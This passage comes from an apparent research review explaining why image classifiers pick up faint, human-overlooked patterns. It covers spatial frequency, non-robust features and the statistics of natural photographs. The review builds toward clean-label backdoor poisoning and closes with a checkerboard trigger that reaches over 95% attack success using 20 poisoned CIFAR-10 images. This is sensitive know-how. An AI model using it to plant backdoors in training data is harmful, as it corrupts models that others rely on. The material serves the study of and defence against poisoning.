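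The cues a network relies on also depend on the images it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images and on aerial and satellite photographs. The networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, which often matters when diagnosing disease from skin or tissue samples. Those trained on aerial and satellite images relied most on texture, probably because fields and residential areas have characteristic patterns but no fixed outline. A trigger that resembles a useful cue in one kind of dataset may therefore not do so in another.

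### The frequencies that people and networks use

Shape and texture are hard to separate cleanly, but researchers can control spatial frequency precisely. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used critical band masking, which adds noise to one range of frequencies, or band, at a time. If noise in a band makes objects hard to recognise, the observer must have been using that band. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so a band from 28 to 56 cycles per image is one octave wide.

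The researchers converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, reduced their contrast to 20% and added noise in seven frequency bands, each an octave wide. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the altered images into 16 categories. For each band, the researchers measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven measurements and recorded its width at half its height.

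The curve for people was 1.0 octave wide and centred near 40 cycles per image, so it ran from about 28 to 56. In an image 224 pixels wide, these frequencies correspond to stripes that repeat every four to eight pixels. The networks' curves were between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide. A three-octave band with the same centre would run from 14 to 112 cycles per image, and 112 is the highest frequency an image of this size can hold.

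The difference in width between the human and network bands is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Noise bands spaced an octave apart cannot measure a width of one octave very precisely. According to the supplement to *Spatial frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, fitting a curve to each participant separately gives an average width of 1.43 octaves. By that estimate, the narrowest network band is about 1.6 times as wide as the human one, rather than more than twice as wide.

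This experiment measures which frequencies people use to recognise objects, whereas the contrast sensitivity curve in the previous section describes which ones they can see. The strongest noise was far from faint, with a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels out of 255. When noise like this fell outside the band that people use, they could still recognise most objects, but the networks often could not. This fits the view of Dujmović and colleagues that networks use features that people can see but ignore.

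A wide band can be useful to a network. *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* (Peiris, Patel and Murray, 2026) compared 18 networks with ideal observers, mathematical models that make the best possible use of the information in an image. The networks' bands averaged about two octaves. The ideal observers were most sensitive to the lowest frequencies and gradually less sensitive to higher ones. Peiris and colleagues conclude that even the networks don't use all the useful frequencies. Ordinary photographs therefore contain information about the class outside the range people depend on, and learning it can help a network classify them.

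Subramanian and colleagues also tested networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training images include small changes designed to fool the network. Stronger adversarial training made the networks better at resisting these changes, but it also widened the band of frequencies they used, up to almost 6 octaves, which made them less like people in this respect.

They suggested that a narrower band might make networks more robust, but later work does not support this. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, trained networks to favour either the human band or low frequencies. Neither preference made the networks more resistant to adversarial changes.

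### What "local" should mean

The tiles in the 6 by 6 shuffle are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches in the best BagNet. Shuffling splits any part of an object that crosses the edge of a tile, but a detail that lies within one tile stays whole. The corner mark is three pixels wide in a 32-pixel image, or just over half the width of a tile at that scale. Burgert and colleagues use "local shape" to mean fairly large pieces of objects, so their finding that CNNs rely on it does not show that networks favour marks as small as this one.

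For the argument from perception, a pattern is best called local if a network can detect it from a small patch alone. The corner mark is local. So are narrow stripes across the whole image, because any patch a few stripes wide contains enough of the pattern to identify it. A local pattern can therefore cover the whole image, and it can be a shape or a texture.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks can use patterns that depend on how distant parts of an image fit together, as opposed to local patterns. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that contain the same 16 square tiles in different arrangements. The tiles might form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network got credit only if it named both correctly, which would happen less than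 2% of the time by chance. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, and ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The best networks came close to human performance.

People can therefore use the overall arrangement when they have to, although participants in the study by Burgert and colleagues hardly needed it. The basic ResNet-50 was mostly unable to use the arrangement.

### How much depends on training

Several comparisons keep a network's design fixed and change only its training. With modern training, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy without local shape, up from 28%. Some of this gain may come from practice, because modern training often covers or swaps parts of images, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge resembles their shuffling test. MobileNetV3 also had modern training but kept only 22%, so a network's design or size probably matters too.

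Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The network's preference for shape rose from 22% to 81%. But Doshi and colleagues found that this kind of training has little or no effect on scores in their tile test, so a network can learn to disregard texture without learning to use the arrangement of the whole object.

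The strongest evidence that training matters comes from two vision transformers of the same design, ViT-B/16. One learned from class labels, and the other, SigLIP, learned to match images with text. They were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76% and 75%, but scored 24% and 78% on the tile test. Good accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses whole objects or local details.

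The order of training can also affect how much a network relies on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on images that imitate how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop from infancy. These networks relied on shape more than any previously reported network.

Training has been less successful at closing the gap in spatial frequency. Subramanian and colleagues tested 76 networks, including CNNs and transformers. Some were trained with labels and others without, and some were trained on repainted or adversarially altered images. All of them used a wider band of spatial frequencies to recognize objects than people do.

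## Predictive patterns that people do not use

If the second premise is right, networks trained on unpoisoned photographs should already use patterns that people ignore. Two terms for such patterns, "shortcut" and "non-robust feature", are easy to confuse.

### Shortcuts and non-robust features

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) mentions Pascal VOC, a photograph collection in which horse pictures carry a source tag. A network can learn to label a picture "horse" when the tag is present. A shortcut may be plainly visible to people, as this tag is.

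The exact definition of a non-robust feature comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one over the dataset. Suppose there are two classes, with y = 1 for airplanes and y = −1 for frogs. A feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

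$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

This means that f tends to be positive for airplanes and negative for frogs. The feature is also robust if it stays useful after the most damaging change δ that the rules allow for each image, so that for some γ above zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but a small change to the image can make it point to the wrong class.

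The effect is easiest to see when the feature is a weighted sum of pixel values. For this case Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that usefulness under attack equals ordinary usefulness minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

Here a is the list of weights and ε is the size of the allowed change. The top of the fraction is the most that a change of size one can move the weighted sum, and the bottom is how much the sum normally varies between images. If a feature's usefulness is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.1, a usefulness of 0.2 remains. If the penalty is 0.5, the usefulness falls to −0.2, and the feature indicates the wrong class. The penalty is large for patterns that vary little between photographs, as fine detail usually does. When Goh compared frogs and trucks in CIFAR-10, high-frequency features were both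 less useful and less robust than low-frequency ones.

Whether a pattern is a shortcut depends on what the label means, while its robustness depends on how large a change is needed to reverse its effect on the network. A bold source tag is a shortcut, but it is robust because no faint change can add or remove it. The grain of a frog's skin may be a real property of frogs, and so a valid cue, but a change too small to notice might reverse its effect.

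### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested in 2019 whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify ordinary photographs. The experiment had five steps.

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. They assigned each training image a new class t. In one version they drew t at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, so that all airplanes, for example, received the same new class.
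3. They changed each image very slightly, so that the first network classified it as t.
4. They labelled the changed image t and trained a new network on these images alone.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In step 3, they looked for the altered image x′ that gave the first network C the lowest loss for class t while staying within a distance ε of the original:

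$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t)$$

On CIFAR-10, the allowed change is about two brightness levels per value if spread evenly over the image. A person still sees an airplane and would call the label "frog" a mistake. The table gives the new network's accuracy on the original test images. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
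|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is the more surprising of the two, because under that rule the visible content predicted the new label perfectly. If every training airplane had the label "frog", a network could fit the data by learning to label things with wings as frogs, and it would then misclassify every airplane in the test. The new network instead classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, so it must have learned something from the faint changes that also holds for ordinary photographs.

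### Criticisms of the experiment

The online journal Distill published several critical comments in August 2019, together with replies from the original researchers.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the faint changes also carried traces of robust features, such as a slight shift in overall colour. To check, Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the randomly labelled images, it classified 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so robust features explain part of the 63.3%. After training on the fixed-rule images, it scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, so the fixed-rule result is better evidence for non-robust features.

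*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without the faint changes to the images. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and used it to relabel the training images. Wallace then kept only the 18,768 images that the network had labelled wrongly and left their pixels unchanged. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. Wallace argues that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, and that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this.

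In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that information passes from one network to the next, but say that it consists of useful features. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A new network trained on that error can learn the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered images so that they fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These images fooled another newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images altered in the standard way. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with images altered this way, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly. Some adversarial changes therefore exploit accidents of a single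 network and contain nothing that another network can use. This result also weakens Wallace's explanation, because these labels also matched the first network's answers, yet the new network did not gain the first network's ability.

The effect appears smaller in Nakkiran's figures than in the original ones. With standard alterations of up to 8 brightness levels, the new network gave the correct class for 23.7% of the test images and the class that the fixed rule had attached to the visible content for 40.4%. When Nakkiran limited the total size of the change instead, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Both kinds of pattern influenced the network, and their relative influence depended on how the images had been altered.

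Goh and Nakkiran both identified a flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though only the robust part predicts anything. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features by this definition. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition allows such mixtures but argue that the fixed-rule experiment rules them out as an explanation. With such a mixture, a small change would reverse only the useless part, and the network would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong class.

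Nakkiran also concluded that a network may learn the wrong association from correctly labelled data. Suppose someone adds the faint patterns of an automobile to every training airplane, keeps the label "airplane", and treats the other classes the same way. The network may then associate automobile patterns with "airplane" and classify ordinary automobiles as airplanes. This is the fixed-rule experiment with the class names shifted, so the same 43.7% applies. This method is not a backdoor, because it changes every image and ruins accuracy on ordinary pictures, but it shows that a network can associate a label with something else even when the label is correct for every picture.

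### Whether these features are useful in general

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features remain useful when a network learns from images alone, without labels. They compared labelled training with three forms of this self-supervised learning: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal responses and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from the original images.

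On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 0.791 of the original accuracy under all four methods, while non-robust features fell to 0.307 under the least favourable one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, non-robust features scored 0.645 with labels, 0.141 with noise removal and 0.074 with matching copies. Adversarial images fooled other networks trained with labels far more often than networks trained by a different method.

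Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and compare them to backdoor patterns. They use "shortcut" more broadly than the definition above, since these features may still predict the label on new photographs. Their result corrects the claim that non-robust features are as informative as the visible ones. It does not contradict the second premise for classifiers trained with labels, which clean-label poisoning targets.

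Li and colleagues also retested a finding by Ilyas and colleagues, who had reported that ordinary training on a dataset intended to contain only robust features produced a network that resisted adversarial changes. Using a stronger attack, Li and colleagues found little resistance. Removing non-robust features from the data, at least by this method, does not make a network safe from small changes.

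### Classifying from fine detail alone

In 2019, Wang and colleagues linked these hidden patterns to spatial frequency by splitting eight CIFAR-10 images into coarse and fine parts. A network classified all eight correctly from the fine part alone and incorrectly from the coarse part alone. The researchers chose these images to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how often it occurs.

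They then trained networks on only one of the parts and tested them on complete images. Networks trained on coarse parts scored between 62% and 77%, depending on where the split fell. Those trained on fine parts scored between 9% and 20%, even though they fitted at least 94% of their own training images. These low scores may partly reflect unfamiliar input rather than a lack of useful fine detail, because the complete test images also contained coarse shading that these networks had never seen. Engstrom and colleagues discuss a separate demonstration in which networks learned to classify correctly from the high-frequency part of the training images.

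Wang and colleagues also tracked what the network learned first. With correct labels, it could classify about 40% of the coarsest versions of its training images after one pass through the data. When they shuffled the labels, it learned almost nothing from those versions. They suggest that the network learns coarse content first because people chose and labelled the pictures by it, so learning it reduces the loss fastest.

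### What "low frequencies first" means

Results like this are often summarised as "networks learn low frequencies first". The phrase usually refers to spectral bias, which concerns a different kind of frequency from the fineness of detail in an image. It therefore does not imply, as some readers assume, that a network cannot easily learn a fine-grained trigger. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, describe a bias towards functions that "vary globally without local fluctuations". A function is the whole rule that turns an input into an output, and its frequency is how rapidly the output changes as the input changes. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) demonstrates the bias on one-dimensional data, which involves no images.

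*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes image frequency from response frequency. Consider a network that classifies any picture covered in narrow stripes as an airplane. As the contrast of the stripes gradually increases, the airplane probability rises once and stays high. The stripes have a high image frequency, but the rule has a low response frequency because its output changes smoothly. A rule whose output switched back and forth with every slight increase in overall brightness would have a high response frequency, even though overall brightness is the lowest-frequency property of an image. Spectral bias makes the stripe rule easy to learn and the brightness rule hard.

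In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured response frequency in image classifiers. They blurred the training labels by an amount that rose and fell in waves as the images changed, then tracked when the network began to reproduce them. It learned slow waves almost at once but did not learn the fastest ones within 250 passes through the data.

They also faded one photograph into another in small steps and recorded the network's output at each step. As training went on, the output became smoother between two images of the same class and changed more sharply between images of different classes. So even response frequency doesn't simply rise during training.

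The two kinds of frequency interact. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks most readily learned label waves that followed the coarse image patterns common in natural photographs. Networks trained on such data can therefore learn coarse detail more readily than fine detail, but spectral bias alone does not imply that they will do so on every dataset.

### Which frequencies a network learns first

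In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested the order of learning directly. They built four artificial datasets of 32 by 32 pixel images, each with four classes, and divided the spatial frequencies into four bands from coarse to fine. In each dataset, one class contained frequencies from a single band, two classes used the other three bands, and the last used all four. One of the three-band classes also had a fixed pattern of eight frequencies that the researchers removed from every other class.

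They scored each class during the first 500 training steps, penalising both missed images and false alarms. In all four datasets, the network learned the class with its own band first, even when that band was the finest. The class with the fixed pattern came next. Three other network designs gave similar results.

The researchers judged that people could also tell the single-band class apart easily, so the fact that the networks learned it early does not show a gap between networks and people. The other comparison is more relevant to the second premise. The class with all four bands and the three-band class without a fixed pattern looked much the same to the researchers, but the networks could separate them. No panel of participants tested this judgement.

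Removing two of the four bands from the test images often made little difference. The networks still recognised most images of the class with the fixed pattern from only part of that pattern.

Real photographs gave a similar result. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues compared the average strength of each frequency across the classes of ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Zebra pictures had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird pictures were unusually weak at almost every frequency. Networks learned both classes early. During the first 1,200 training steps, their "zebra" answers were more often right than their other answers, and they recognized a larger share of the hummingbirds than of most other classes.

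### Keeping only 5% of the frequencies

To find out which frequencies a trained network relied on, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues removed them one at a time from the pictures of a class and measured how much the loss rose. They kept only the 5% whose removal raised the loss most. They then filtered every test picture to leave only those frequencies, including pictures from the other nine classes.

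The test measures what share of the class's own pictures the network still recognises and what share of other pictures it now assigns to the class. If both shares are high, those few frequencies are enough to make the network choose the class whatever the picture shows, and the researchers call this a frequency shortcut. The table gives the two shares in that order.

| Network and training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat | Airliner |
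|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80% / 12% | 54% / 19% | 80% / 4% | 8% / 0% |
| ResNet-18, AutoAugment | 26% / 1% | 18% / 6% | 22% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| ResNet-18, AugMix | 16% / 1% | 88% / 24% | 34% / 3% | 8% / 1% |
| ResNet-18, repainted pictures | 6% / 0% | 6% / 6% | 98% / 55% | 46% / 13% |
| ResNet-50 | 16% / 5% | 70% / 23% | 42% / 4% | 54% / 22% |
| VGG-16 | 6% / 5% | 70% / 42% | 66% / 4% | 18% / 1% |

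With unfiltered pictures, the ResNet-18 in the first row mislabeled only 0.2% of the other images as zebras. It also classified a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra with high confidence. Stripes are a valid cue for zebras, so this frequency shortcut is not a shortcut in the stricter sense, but the model errs by treating them as sufficient.

Larger networks did not solve the problem. The 50-layer ResNet relied less on a few frequencies for zebras, but more for container ships and airliners. A vision transformer recognised 82% of Siamese cats from the frequencies that had mattered to a ResNet-18. It also assigned 22% of the other pictures to that class. Different designs learned the same pattern because it was in the data. A larger network can learn more complicated rules, but the simple rule still reduces the loss just as well.

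Augmentation, or randomly altering training images to add variety, changed which patterns were easy to use. AutoAugment weakened the effect for both zebras and container ships, while AugMix weakened it for zebras but strengthened it for container ships. Training on repainted pictures made texture unreliable, and the network came to rely on a few coarse frequencies that outline a Siamese cat. An augmentation can disrupt one simple pattern and leave another intact or make it more distinctive.

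The filter removes 95% of the frequencies, including most of the information that would identify a truck, so these figures don't show how useful the remaining frequencies would be to a model in a complete image. A backdoor trigger has to work with that information still present.

### When coarse patterns displace better ones

In June 2026, Şirin and colleagues found the opposite imbalance in tasks that depend on texture, including identifying tissue in microscope scans, fabrics in photographs and types of ground. The networks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, even though fine detail should matter most in these tasks. Most earlier studies of frequency used CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where the classes are objects.

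To measure how well the rest of the image predicts the label, the researchers removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test images and trained new networks. Accuracy improved by up to 10 percentage points. On the ground images, a ResNet-50's average accuracy over six training settings rose from 69.0% to 76.8% after they removed the four lowest frequency components. The networks trained on the original images had therefore not made full use of the finer detail in them.

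Şirin and colleagues attribute the low-frequency patterns to background effects such as shading and the camera. These patterns are few and simple, whereas the useful fine detail is spread over many components. Şirin and colleagues cite earlier theory that simple features gain weight faster in training. Because the networks relied on these patterns, simulated fog, which mainly alters coarse brightness, sharply reduced their accuracy. Removing the lowest frequencies recovered up to 40 points of accuracy.

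Removing low frequencies did not always help. It made vision transformers worse at classifying fabrics. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images of galaxies and satellite scenes by about one point, which suggests that coarse content is a valid cue for these images. The gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.6 points. Among large pretrained models, DINOv2 improved slightly without the lowest frequencies, DINOv3 hardly changed and CLIP lost much of its accuracy.

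### What decides which band a network uses

Networks in these experiments learned from coarse shading, fine stripes and an unusual lack of detail, so they don't prefer one frequency band in all cases. How easily a pattern separates the classes in the training set best predicts whether a network will use it. Networks are more likely to use a pattern that is common in one class, rare in the others and simple enough to learn from a few components. The network's design and training method also affect which patterns it uses, as the vision transformer and augmentation results show.

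Networks do not use every predictive pattern they are given. On the ground images, finer detail supported better predictions, but the networks underused it. The second premise is still sound as a statement about what networks can do. Someone who plants a pattern in correctly labelled images, however, needs one that is easy to learn as well as predictive, and how easy it is to learn depends on how it stands out from the photographs around it.

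## Why a faint repeated pattern is easy for a network to separate

The third premise is that some patterns people overlook or discount are easy for a network to separate from the rest of the image. How easy depends less on how much the pattern changes the pixels than on how often similar variations occur naturally in photographs. A faint pattern that almost never occurs in photographs can be easier to separate than a bold one that resembles ordinary shading.

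### Measuring a pattern against natural variation

Treat an image as a list x of its pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. Two statistics summarise a collection of clean images. The mean μ is the average list, and the covariance Σ is a table that records how the values vary together:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[x], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top\big]$$

The entry for two pixels is large and positive if they tend to be brighter or darker than average together, as neighbouring pixels usually do.

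Now consider a simple detector that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, wᵀx. Its output varies from photograph to photograph with variance wᵀΣw. Adding the same pattern δ at strength α to an image raises the output by αwᵀδ and leaves the variance as it was, provided no pixel hits pure black or white. The detector separates altered from unaltered images well if the rise is large compared with the standard deviation:

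$$\frac{\alpha\, w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}$$

To find the best weights, write wᵀδ as the product of Σ^{1/2}w and Σ^{−1/2}δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two lists never exceeds the product of their lengths, then gives

$$w^\top\delta \;\le\; \sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\;\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

No detector of this kind can therefore do better than

$$D = \alpha\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

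and the weights w = Σ⁻¹δ achieve it. D is the number of standard deviations by which the pattern moves an image. Yang and colleagues use an equivalent measure, the Fisher discriminant ratio, which equals D²/2. If the outputs follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the two groups sorts about 69% of images correctly when D is 1 and 98% when D is 4.

A faint pattern can still be easy to separate because Σ⁻¹ scales each change according to how much images already vary in that direction. Suppose images vary in only two independent directions, with a standard deviation of 20 in the first and 1 in the second. A change of size 2 moves an image by 0.1 standard deviations in the first direction and by 2 in the second, although the pixels change by the same amount.

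### Photographs vary little in fine detail

For real photographs, Σ has a simple structure if their statistics are the same in every part of the picture. In that case the striped waves of the Fourier transform are approximately the independent directions of variation, as *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) explains. The variance along each wave is the photographs' average power P(k) at that frequency, so the formula becomes a sum over frequencies:

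$$\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta \;\approx\; \sum_k \frac{|\hat\delta(k)|^2}{P(k)}$$

Here δ̂(k) is the strength of the pattern at frequency k. A pattern of a given strength is easier to separate at frequencies where photographs have little power.

Researchers have known since the 1980s that this power falls steeply with frequency, roughly as 1/f². *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies for a photograph of the Okavango Delta in Botswana. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) finds a slope close to −2 over more than a tenfold range of frequencies in a larger collection. The usual explanation, which *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) summarises, is that photographs are collages of independent objects of many sizes. The regularity is hard to disturb. When Ruderman reduced greyscale photographs to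 pure black and white, the exponent changed by only 0.01 (described in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, 2025).

If the 1/f² rule holds exactly, photographs have 16² = 256 times less power in a wave that repeats 16 times across the picture than in one that repeats once, so their standard deviation is 16 times smaller at 16 cycles. In a CIFAR-10 image, 16 cycles means alternating light and dark columns one pixel wide, the finest stripes possible. If that standard deviation were 32 brightness levels at 1 cycle, it would be 2 at 16 cycles. Adding a wave of 4 levels would then move an image by one eighth of a standard deviation at 1 cycle and by 2 standard deviations at 16 cycles.

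The true ratio for CIFAR-10 may be larger than 16. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) ranks the independent directions of variation in CIFAR-10 and finds that variance falls as the rank to the power −1.29 over the first 100. The 1/f² rule would give a power of −1, because the number of waves below a given frequency grows as the square of that frequency. If the steeper decline continued to the finest stripes, the ratio would be about 36. This estimate is rough because the first 100 directions are mostly coarse and include colour as well as brightness. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) finds a similar decline in photographs of faces and in patches of ImageNet pictures, where variation is also largest at low frequencies.

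### A precise form of the mismatch

As stripes become finer past the peak of the contrast sensitivity curve, a person needs more contrast to see them, but a detector matched to the photographs needs less.

For faint patterns, the mismatch exists when α is below the contrast a person needs to see δ, but D = α√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) is well above 1. The first condition depends on the eye, the screen and the viewing distance, while the second depends only on the image files. Enlarging the picture on the screen can therefore make the pattern visible without changing D.

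Human vision partly resembles the detector. Zhang and colleagues measured a masking rule in which similar background texture hides a pattern, and this rule works much like the detector's division by natural variation. But the eye also has limits on seeing very fine, faint detail, and a network that reads pixel values directly does not have those limits.

Networks can use the directions in which photographs vary least. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) shows a CIFAR-10 picture of a frog split into bands by variance and by frequency. People cannot perceive the bands with the least variance or the finest detail, but deep networks trained on such bands alone still classify images with some accuracy.

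### Why a small patch also stands out

A corner mark looks like the opposite of a faint pattern over the whole image, but the same formula covers both. Take a plain bright patch w pixels wide in a picture N pixels wide. Along one direction, its strength at f cycles per image is proportional to

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f w/N)}{\sin(\pi f/N)}\right|$$

For a patch three pixels wide in a 32-pixel image, the strength is 2.96 at 1 cycle, 1.00 at 8 cycles, nearly zero at 11 and 1.00 again at 16, so it is spread over almost the whole range of frequencies. The strength of a bar 16 pixels wide is far more concentrated at low frequencies, at 10.2 for 1 cycle and about 1.0 for 15. Moving the patch within the picture shifts the waves sideways without changing their strengths. The black-and-white mark in the airplane example also alternates inside the patch, which adds more fine detail.

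A small patch is separable mostly because of its high frequencies. The plain patch is three times as strong at 1 cycle as at 16, but under the 1/f² rule the 16-cycle part contributes about 29 times as much to δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

The result can also be explained without waves. For a change to a single pixel, D is the size of the change divided by the typical error in predicting that pixel from all the others. Suppose a pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 60 levels across photographs, but predicting it from its neighbours gives a typical error of 6 levels. A change of 30 levels is then half the pixel's standard deviation, but five times the typical prediction error.

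In some image datasets, a region doesn't vary from one image to the next. The corner that Gu and colleagues used in their digit experiment was always dark, so even a slight brightening there would perfectly separate marked digits from clean ones. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for relabelled data. If clean data don't vary in some direction, a trigger of any size along that direction can succeed, given enough training data and a flexible enough model.

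### How a convolutional network detects such patterns

D is the best score for a detector that can give every pixel its own weight. A convolutional network instead slides small filters over the whole image, but those filters suit both kinds of pattern.

A filter two pixels wide and two high can have weights of +1 and −1 in the top row and −1 and +1 in the bottom row. Its output is zero wherever brightness is even or rises steadily in any direction. Adding a checkerboard that makes alternate pixels 3 levels lighter and 3 levels darker shifts the output by 12. The filter therefore cancels the coarse shading that dominates photographs and keeps the fine checkerboard.

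Repetition makes the faint signal reliable. If natural texture gives the filter's output a standard deviation of 12 levels from place to place, a shift of 12 levels is easy to miss in any single spot. A CIFAR-10 image contains 256 separate blocks of this size. If the blocks were independent, averaging over them would reduce the standard deviation 16-fold, so the same shift would equal 16 standard deviations. Neighbouring blocks in real photographs are not independent, so the real gain is smaller. Many convolutional networks average their final responses over the whole image, which lets weak evidence from every part add up.

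A corner mark doesn't repeat, but it changes a few pixels by much more than a faint pattern does. Changing all 1,024 pixels by 10 levels gives a total squared change of 102,400 in each colour. Turning nine mid-grey pixels black or white, a change of about 127 levels each, gives about 145,000. A small filter can match the mark's sharp edges, and because the network applies the same filters everywhere, it doesn't need a separate one for the corner.

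### The checkerboard experiment

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues published a test of this account. They looked for the pattern with the largest δᵀΣ⁻¹δ when no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, and they did so without measuring Σ. Instead, they assumed that photographs are smooth, meaning that pixels sharing an edge tend to have similar brightness. They also required the pattern to be the same in red, green and blue. For a pattern g with values between −1 and 1, the quantity to maximise is then

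$$\lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours}}(g_i-g_j)^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_i g_i^2$$

where λ and β are positive constants. A squared difference between neighbours can be at most 4, when one pixel is at 1 and the other at −1, and each g_i² can be at most 1. Pixels that alternate like the squares of a chessboard reach all these limits at once, so no pattern can score higher. The only other pattern that scores as high is the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped.

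The smoothness assumption is closely related to the 1/f² rule. For coarse waves, the first sum grows as the square of the frequency, as would the result of dividing by a 1/f² power spectrum. The highest-scoring pattern depends on which pixels count as neighbours. If diagonal neighbours also count, with more than about half the weight of the others, one-pixel stripes score higher than the checkerboard.

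The researchers then added the checkerboard to correctly labelled images of one class and trained networks on four datasets. These included CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small images, and CelebA-8, which has eight classes of face photographs.

| Dataset | Images altered | Poisoning rate | Perturbation bound | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 10/255 | 95.72% |
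| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10/255 | 96.39% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.012% | 10/255 | 100% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 0.4% | 16/255 | 83.76% |

Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of what networks trained on unaltered data achieved. The networks trained on unaltered data assigned at most 5.2% of images with the checkerboard to the target class, so the response came from training on the altered images. The success on CIFAR-10 didn't depend on choosing airplane as the target, since the success rate averaged 93.04% over all ten classes.

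The researchers suggest that the pattern worked best on faces because those images have smoother backgrounds, and they describe IN-100 as the hardest dataset partly because of its richer texture. Both observations fit the formula, in which natural fine detail reduces D, but they are weak evidence for it because the datasets also differ in resolution, number of classes and number of altered images.

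Seven other methods with the same perturbation bound did much worse than the checkerboard on CIFAR-10 when 20 images carried the trigger, and the best reached 10.18%. Several of them exceed 90% with 500 images and their own published settings. The checkerboard's advantage is therefore clearest when very few images carry the trigger.

### A separable pattern and a learned one

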